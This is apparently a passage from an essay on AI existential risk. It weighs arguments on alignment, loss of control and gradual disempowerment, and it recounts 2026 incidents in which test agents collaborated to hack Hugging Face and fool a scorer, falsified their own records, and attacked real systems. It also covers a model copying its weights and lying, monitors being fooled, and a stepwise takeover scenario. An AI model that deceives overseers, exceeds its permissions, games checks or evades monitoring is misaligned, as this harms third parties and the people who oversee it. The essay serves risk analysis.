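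Yudkowsky and Soares also use computer security as a comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". A program can work correctly through years of normal use and then fail on one strange input chosen by an attacker. The concern is that a superintelligence would find similarly strange cases that its designers never considered. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, criticize the book for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. That criticism is partly right here, because designers can use the comparison to identify what kind of failure to look for, but not to estimate how often an AI will behave like an attacker.

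Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent in 2023, thinks the comparison is mostly wrong. He argues that when developers train a model, nobody is searching for flaws in their method. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer system will soon block almost none, because the attackers adapt. An alignment technique that produces a well-behaved AI 99 per cent of the time doesn't degrade like this, because training involves no adversary working to defeat it. A misaligned AI would be an adversary, but it would exist only after alignment had failed.

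Pope accepts that hostile users are a real problem. People constantly try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but the chatbots don't look for ways to trick themselves. He thinks an AI can be aligned without withstanding every possible input. Even a very moral person might do something terrible after enough pain or exhaustion, and we don't conclude that everyone is immoral. It matters more whether the person tries to avoid such situations, and Pope expects that teaching an AI to do this will be much easier than teaching it to resist every input.

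Other researchers replied that even if training is not hostile, it can produce a hostile system when developers choose the goal or the examples poorly. Developers therefore have to ask, before training begins, what a very capable system would do with the goal they plan to give it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would work against its makers, but he and his critics disagreed about how easy it is to avoid creating one. Pope thought that large models already inferred people's intentions fairly well from limited examples, while his critics thought that most combinations of goal and examples would go wrong.

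Over many models, the risk implied by the 99 per cent figure also depends on whether failures are independent. If each of 100 successive models has an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance that at least one will be is 63 per cent, the same as for a century at 1 per cent a year. If the technique instead works for all of them or for none, the chance remains 1 per cent. Failures that coincide therefore reduce the risk from a series of models, where one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, although they increase the risk for a set of layers, where every layer has to fail. Pope's technique would be close to a solution if it kept improving or if its successes carried over from each model to the next.

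His point about timing is correct, but alignment could fail partway through training. Dung and Mai cite tentative evidence that capable models may pretend to share their developers' goals. If a model began to do this early, developers would face an opponent for the rest of its training. The training process would still be neutral, but the model might behave in ways that kept the process from changing it. Developers might then unknowingly use methods designed for a cooperative model on a deceptive one.

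*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, applies a rule from that work to alignment: "security doesn't happen by accident". A system will not resist a particular kind of failure unless somebody designed it to. Pope's argument is a good reason not to demand that a training method survive every conceivable attack, but it gives no reason to relax the safeguards around a finished model, such as monitoring, restricted access and the means of shutting it down. Those safeguards exist in case training fails, and a model whose training has failed may well behave like an attacker.

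## Is failure all or nothing?

Safeguards around a finished model are most useful if failures vary in size, because a monitor or a restricted permission can then limit the damage. In his third premise, Yampolskiy denies that failures vary in this way, holding that a superintelligence is either safe and controlled or it is not. Read literally, that is true of anything, since a car is also either roadworthy or not. The premise is informative only if it means that any failure of control is total.

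### When correction stops working

The best argument for the premise is that a small flaw would be as permanent as a large one if nobody could correct it. People tolerate flawed systems because somebody can fix them. If tax software overcharges one person in a thousand, the tax office refunds the money and changes the program. But if the software could stop anyone from changing it, the overcharging would continue indefinitely.

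A simple model shows why an error's initial size might matter so little. Suppose that in each round of an AI system's work, its errors grow or shrink by some factor, after people have corrected what they can. If the factor is 0.5, an error that affects 10 per cent of decisions affects fewer than 0.1 per cent after seven rounds. If the factor is 1.5, the same error spreads to every decision in about six rounds, and an error that starts a hundred times smaller does so in about 17. Better initial alignment delays the spread by about eleven rounds but doesn't prevent it, because the outcome depends on whether the factor is above or below one.

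The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a similar process in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, though she does not think it is the only route to catastrophe. In her example, a superintelligence acquires computing power as a step towards some other goal. The extra power makes it better at acquiring more, and each round leaves people less able to intervene. A population of predators shrinks when it runs out of prey, but nothing comparable would limit this system. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event".

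This argument supports a narrower claim than Yampolskiy's. Two uncorrectable systems could both be permanent and still differ enormously in how much harm they do. One might kill everyone, while the other might govern people slightly worse than they would have governed themselves. The argument also applies only once a system can block correction, and failures before that point can be partial. The line at a factor of one is sharp, but a society could drift towards it over many years.

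### Degrees of lost control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things:

- People can choose their goals and change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
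- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system pursue goals that fit together.

Each of these can partly fail, so control is "not a binary state". People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, residents may still be able to vote out their mayor after their city loses control of its traffic lights. One group may keep control while another loses it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from achieving their goals.

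At Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix and colleagues divided loss of control into degrees, using the scale of economic damage described earlier.

| Degree | What happens | Boundary | Scenarios with a dollar estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which people can easily contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
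| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent damage, notably human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American government assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Their examples of deviation include a coding system that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

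In one scenario from the middle category, between safe control and the loss of everything, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow.

Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in the middle category, but this reflects which scenarios researchers have described in enough detail to estimate the losses, not how likely they are. Definitions also differ on whether loss of control can be temporary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which they might regain. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". The second definition makes loss of control much closer to all or nothing because it excludes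 most of the recoverable cases.

A slow transfer of power might hardly show up on a scale of economic damage, but Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost and the damage comes later.

### One blow or many

On the conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger from superintelligence is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

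The important quantity is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and repair itself. A country with trusted institutions, spare capacity and solvent banks can survive a long blackout. The same blackout may do far more damage if fraud has ruined the country's banks, fake recordings have destroyed trust in official announcements and its neighbours have become hostile. Each earlier harm also makes the next one harder to repair. A society can partly recover along the way, and Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag, but the overall trend is towards fragility.

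She illustrates this with the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040 and named after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe what they see or hear cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

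The disaster does not require a superintelligence, and no single system causes it, but the lights still go out on a particular day. Someone investigating only that day would blame the cyberattack, even though a healthier society might have survived the same attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could spread, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. The world recovered from that disruption, and interconnection can also give survivors access to other people's food and expertise.

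### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Society might also keep working while people gradually lost influence over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. A version of the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

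Even an unkind employer needs workers who are healthy enough to work, and those workers can strike. An unkind ruler also needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Similarly, a culture whose beliefs left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would usually die out with them.

Suppose AI then becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. The process might go as follows.

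1. Companies replace workers with AI, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink, and with them people's power to strike. The state gets more of its revenue from automated companies and has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content.
3. AI produces more of what people read, watch and talk to. Ideas can now spread even if they make people less able to look after themselves, because the economy no longer needs them to be productive.
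4. People try to use the state to protect their position, but the companies that benefit from automation use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

The fourth step is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would stop the process. Each institution that might correct the others is under pressure too. The process doesn't require anyone to seize power, and each AI system might be doing what its operators asked.

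The process could start before AI can replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event. In the scenario it describes, people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. In Carlsmith's correlated strategic advantage, many AI agents seek power without coordinating, whereas gradual loss of control does not require them to seek power.

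### Would people turn back?

The researcher Tom Davidson objects in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a slow process leaves time to respond. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to stop. But people could study gradual disempowerment as it developed, with help from powerful AI, and everyone would have more reason to solve the problem as it got worse.

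Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. If AI does earn wages, governments can tax them. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If alignment works, they will have honest and extremely capable AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small elite. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

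Kulveit answers in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that people can keep formal power but lose real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit expects an AI working for a government department to serve the department rather than the minister who nominally runs it. People who lived on investments would also depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf adds that a worker who loses their savings can earn more money, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

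Another reader points out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. This weakens the idea of a smooth and unnoticed transfer of power, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, since the kings resisted and lost.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects more resistance than these scenarios include. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also organise against technologies that harm them, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that the process would look the same everywhere, because the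 European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each slow or redirect it.

But the same social forces can make a change hard to reverse. Jedlička describes "lock-in", in which a choice becomes entrenched because people have spent money on it, built their routines around it and coordinated with others who made the same choice. Railway gauges are a standard example. Replacing a gauge is technically simple, but trains, tracks and stations all have to change together, which is expensive. Sometimes it takes a shock to make the expense worthwhile, as when the Civil War helped the United States replace more than twenty incompatible gauges with one.

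Competition is a harder problem because whoever turns back first can fall behind. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over everything they own. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up, even if they cared about the distant future. Davidson replies that governments can regulate companies and that only a few states lead in AI. Whether that is enough depends on trust between those states, since even well-advised leaders may be unable to agree on what each should give up.

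Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. A well-aligned system might govern more wisely and less selfishly than people do. This possibility is a reason not to treat all delegation as failure. But it also makes it more important that people can take decisions back, because they may be wrong about whether a system is well aligned.

### The grid, the courts and the army

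Suppose a country delegates three of its essential institutions to AI over thirty years. Each step improves the service.

| Stage | What people delegate | What they would need to take it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI balances the power grid, and engineers can override it | An instruction to the engineers |
| 2 | AI runs the grid alone, and the engineers have retired | Two years of training, with blackouts in the meantime |
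| 3 | AI decides court cases, and judges only sign the rulings | A new law, and officials willing to enforce it even if the courts object |
| 4 | AI commands the army, and few human soldiers remain | The army system's cooperation, or a way to disable it |

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer authority, then lose meaningful agency, and finally lose every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since along the way people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

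At the first stage, people have kept all three. At the second, they still have the right to replace the system, but doing so would now cause serious hardship. A government that ordered two years of blackouts to replace it would probably lose the next election. Recovery is still possible, because human judges and soldiers would carry out the decision.

The third stage is less visible. The courts may be faster and fairer than before, but they now also decide whether an order to remove AI from the grid is lawful. If they rule that it isn't, the government can still change the law or defy the ruling, and call on people to enforce its decision, but recovery might now require a constitutional crisis.

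In this order, people are most likely to lose the ability to recover at the fourth stage. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or side with a parliament against a court, but an automated army may do neither. If it is instructed to obey only lawful orders, and the automated courts decide what is lawful, both systems could block a change while working exactly as designed. The loss may also be hard to foresee. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small reductions in human control until they have already given up their authority.

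The fourth stage is not fatal by itself, though. People can reverse every stage if the army's system reliably accepts new instructions from an elected government. If it doesn't, they might still stop it by cutting off its electricity, but only if they can control the grid. Letting the engineers retire seemed harmless at the second stage, but by the fourth it has removed the last means of correction.

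The chance to recover could also disappear before the army is handed over. Suppose the handover is a year away, and the government is unwilling to delay it because a rival's automated forces are faster. Training new engineers takes two years, so it is already too late to regain control of the grid before the handover, even though the army is still entirely human and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

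The answer also depends on who loses control. If five ministers keep a code that the army's system always obeys, most citizens may have lost control while those five have not. This would be the concentration of power that Davidson expects. Other countries that have kept their institutions under human control might be able to help, so the loss in one country need not be permanent for humanity. That protection would be much weaker if military competition had pushed every country through the same four stages.

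### What counts as the failure

The phrase "a single failure" describes a superintelligence that quickly prevents anyone from stopping it, but not the example that unfolds in stages. The engineers' retirement, the court reform and the handover of the army all contributed, and none would have been enough alone, so it would be misleading to call the last one the failure.

When failure is gradual, a better measure is a society's ability to correct its mistakes. That ability can decline little by little and still reach a point below which people cannot restore it. Yampolskiy's premise is therefore right that there may be a threshold, but wrong if it implies that only crossing it counts as failure.

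The choice of unit affects what people should monitor. For the decisive kind of risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to controls on nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she recommends many monitoring bodies that share information about different parts of society, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can see. In the staged example, a test of the newest army system might find nothing wrong, but a yearly drill in which people tried to run the grid without AI would have revealed the problem decades earlier.

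## AI failures that were also cybersecurity failures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a cybersecurity failure because the agents entered the systems without authorization, and also an AI failure because no person had told them to. Most arguments about the five premises concern systems that don't exist yet, but this incident left a long record of what the agents did and how people responded.

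Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the company's version, which it also set out in a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on why the agents acted as they did. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. They needed AI to get through so many transcripts, and according to Platformer, they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, had misled them in its analysis.

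### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking ability. In each test, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

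Some of the tests may have been impossible. OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tests the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help in a shared system for installing software, and others found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the system as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

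Wijk and colleagues describe agents that were surprisingly organised. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tests but give the group useful information.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any test. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could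 not have improved their scores.

These motives come from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. It often shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in.

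OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for each other and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders of the later response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
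| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared software system until it crashed | Staff repaired it, which also erased the message board, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect the danger |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed passwords and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

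In the main attack, agents gained administrative access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. Most of the agents, including the coordinators, then stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says nobody knows why they stopped.

### Damage and repair

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, adds that the customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently all connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software. The agents also used or read four accounts on other companies'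 services. Willison (2026) reports a separate, undisclosed attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a public software library, so the list of victims may be incomplete.

The disclosed damage is far too small to count as a cyber catastrophe. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it would be a deviation, the mildest degree of lost control. But they used a dollar estimate for both of the scale's axes, severity and persistence, so the scale doesn't account for hundreds of agents acting against OpenAI's intentions for days before the company knew.

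Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the break-in to the police and disclosed it on 16 July. Its monitoring tools had detected the pattern of an attack but did not alert anyone in time. When its staff tried to reconstruct events with Anthropic's models, the models' safety filters could not tell investigators from attackers. The models refused much of the work, which slowed the repair. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, the staff used a Chinese model on their own hardware instead.

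OpenAI was slower to notice. On 19 July, agents in a different test used keys left behind by the earlier agents to take control of an OpenAI research cluster, which set off an alert. Responders stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and rebuilt the cluster. By 23 July, they had shut down the research model and locked away its weights. The earlier agents had stopped running a week before, but their keys still worked.

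OpenAI then paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company now uses software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

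OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

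In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued the attack.
- An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.
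- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, insisting in its reasoning that everything was simulated. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but revised that judgement in September after a longer investigation. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. They found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

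The assessment is also relevant to OpenAI's remedy. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Two later models did better but were still far from safe. In a simulated version of the exercise, they would take a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

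### Testing the premises

Yampolskiy's claim is about superintelligence, so no incident involving 2026 models can refute it. But such incidents can show whether AI failures are starting to have the features he expects.

So far, people have been able to recover from these failures. The victims changed their passwords, the developers withdrew or restricted the models, and both companies rewrote their procedures, much as they would after an ordinary break-in. The loss of control was also only partial. Some agents refused to join the attack, one of Anthropic's models stopped on its own, and OpenAI could end its tests as soon as it understood what was happening.

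But the small amount of harm is weak evidence that people could have limited it, because it reflects the agents' goal more than the strength of the defences. The agents in the July attack wanted information about a scorer. They issued some destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud systems, but always in a trial mode that shows what a command would do without carrying it out. They already had administrative access, which they could have used to delete data if their goal had required it.

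OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the attack, in May, June and early July, when the consequences were still small. The July repair closed the routes that staff knew about, but agents found another one the day after testing resumed. People had several chances to learn, as Yampolskiy's critics would expect, but used most of them badly.

The agents defeated the sealed environment, which depended on software with previously unknown flaws, but several other safeguards were absent. OpenAI had not given these agents the instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its products, and it had not monitored their reasoning. When it later tested the effect of its usual ChatGPT instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore good evidence that a single safeguard can fail, but poor evidence about what happens when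 all the available safeguards are in place.

The evidence better supports Yampolskiy's premise that people can't rehearse with a superintelligence. In July, a rehearsal turned into a real attack, which was survivable at that level of capability. Anthropic's four incidents followed the same pattern. Tests of dangerous abilities need stronger containment as the abilities grow, and developers have to build that containment before they know how capable the new model is.

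Recovery was easier than after ordinary cybercrime because these attackers ran on machines that OpenAI controlled. A company under attack from a foreign gang usually can't reach the attackers' computers, but OpenAI could stop all of these attackers, restrict access to the model and change how it trained the next one. A developer has this advantage only while it has the only copies of the model.

### Was it halfway to a takeover?

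Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion than most commentators. Platformer reported that she wrote on Substack, in a personal capacity, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

She compares the agents' behaviour in July with the misbehaviour publicly known about six months earlier, when a typical case involved a single agent that edited a test so that its program would pass, or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on projects that outlasted individual members, and some made sacrifices for the group. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained entries that misreported what an agent had done, all on a small scale. The agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, but people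 would have read the same records.

Cotra thinks another change of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. From there, she considers it plausible that events would continue as follows:

1. The hidden agents weaken the systems that the company uses to detect them.
2. The company keeps building more capable models, and the agents draw these into the operation.
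3. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the development of its successors.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, which can then seize power.

Ajeya Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the hidden operation, not the whole sequence. She accepts that the July agents made little effort to deceive human investigators, but thinks they could easily have deceived them if that had been their aim. Because later agents might hide better, she said on the *Ajeya Cotra* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that this might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

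Many security specialists thought the attack resembled more familiar ones. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said "the front door was left open" on some of the other accounts the agents used. Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar called the attack more a failure of defence than unusually good offence. The Next Web, which quotes both, notes that most of the about 17,600 recorded actions failed. The agents were persistent and extremely noisy, and a careful human attacker would have been much harder to catch. Recorded Future also describes the methods as largely familiar, and blames the company for removing safeguards without strengthening the surrounding controls. But it accepts that agents were not previously known to have carried out a whole attack of this kind by themselves.

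In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus is somewhat comforted that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test and had not set themselves a high-level goal. But he expects more such incidents, because he thinks every guardrail so far has been permeable. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but he thought the models had become strong enough for a failed test to harm real systems.

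Some of this disagreement comes from timing. The Next Web's article appeared about a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, when the attack still looked like the work of one persistent agent. The number of agents and the way they cooperated became clear later. Carlsmith had suggested that AI systems might fail to combine against people because they lacked a private channel. The July agents, though far from superintelligent, built one out of a tool for installing software. Poor network security explains how they could build it, but not why most of the agents that found the channel then joined an attack.

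Cotra's figure is harder to defend as a measurement, because it isn't a probability and there is no scale for measuring what counts as halfway to a takeover. She bases it on how much the agents' behaviour changed over about six months, and assumes that another change of that size would bring them close to taking over. In terms of the five links from failure to existential catastrophe, the incident involved harmful behaviour and access, and the damage spread to a second company. Intervention was late but worked, and recovery was quick. The later steps of her sequence depend on how much authority people hand over and whether they notice what is wrong, and the July incident provided little evidence about either.

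For the next year or two, both interpretations support much the same measures, since better isolation and monitoring would help whether the main fault lay in the network or in the agents. If what happened in July was a lapse in security, developers can reasonably carry on once they have fixed it, but if Cotra is right, they also need to know why the agents were so willing to cooperate against them.

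### Starting an operation and keeping it going

METR had considered a similar danger before the attack. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined whether AI agents inside a company could begin a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

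METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. However, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more durable rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check, such as finding weaknesses in software. They were considerably worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes flagrantly. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something flagrant to gain long-term power.

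METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring software. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company playing a hostile model, and managed to disable or fool the software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This makes the result less alarming, because current models have to do most of their difficult thinking in writing. The protection would weaken if models became able to plan without writing their reasoning down.

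The July attack fits both halves of METR's finding. Agents began a large unauthorised project and pursued it for days without OpenAI's knowledge. Once OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July, it needed only a day to link its agents to Hugging Face and less than a week to shut the model down. But the agents were not a full rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them and supplied their computing power, and they could work only while their tests lasted. They would have been much harder to stop if they had found computers of their own and copied the model onto them.

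### When a stolen model can't be recalled

A model consists of its weights (the numbers set in training) and fairly standard software. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's monitors, usage limits or off switch.

Most stolen secrets can be made useless afterwards. When OpenAI told Hugging Face in July that agents had taken some of its passwords and keys, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. A developer can't do this with stolen model weights, because the copy keeps working whatever happens to the original. Even if the police arrest the thief or seize the thief's computers, the developer may never know whether another copy exists.

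An existential catastrophe could begin with an ordinary-looking theft. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws. Nobody notices any harm on the first day. The group then trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and uses hundreds of copies to attack power companies and hospitals. The developer can observe the copies only from the outside and cannot turn them off.

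If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't monitor that copy, restrict access to it or shut it down. A company that counted these as three independent layers would have overestimated its protection, because a single theft removes all three.

The theft of a model would lead to an existential catastrophe only if the model were capable of far more than the July agents were and people failed at every later stage. Large models need a lot of specialised hardware and electricity, which limits who can run many copies and gives investigators something to look for. Defenders may have newer models than the stolen one. The victims of an attack could disconnect their systems and repair them, as Hugging Face did.

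A model might also copy itself. Fortune (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which Claude 3 Opus copied what were presented as its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers. The models in these tests were strongly instructed to pursue a goal, and the weights were not real, so the result is evidence about their behaviour but not about whether they could escape from a real company. Fortune adds that OpenAI could still identify the model behind the July attack and control access to it. The loss of control would have been greater if a model had spread to other machines. That would also have undermined the reassuring half of METR's finding, since a company can shut down only the copies it can reach.

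RAND has defined five security levels for weights, according to the strongest attackers that a developer's protections should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and people inside the company |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
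| 5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

The appropriate security level depends on what a thief could do with the model. Protection against the first two groups may be enough for a weak chatbot. If a model could help someone cause a global catastrophe, states would have a strong reason to steal it, and only the highest levels would be adequate.

The July agents don't fit neatly into this order. Like insiders, they started within the company's network and used credentials it had given them, but hundreds of them worked together around the clock, which is more than a company would expect from a disloyal employee. A developer that plans for level 3 may therefore need to treat its own models as possible insiders. Even if its weights are perfectly protected, a model can still do harm from the developer's own computers, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

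## How the probabilities are estimated

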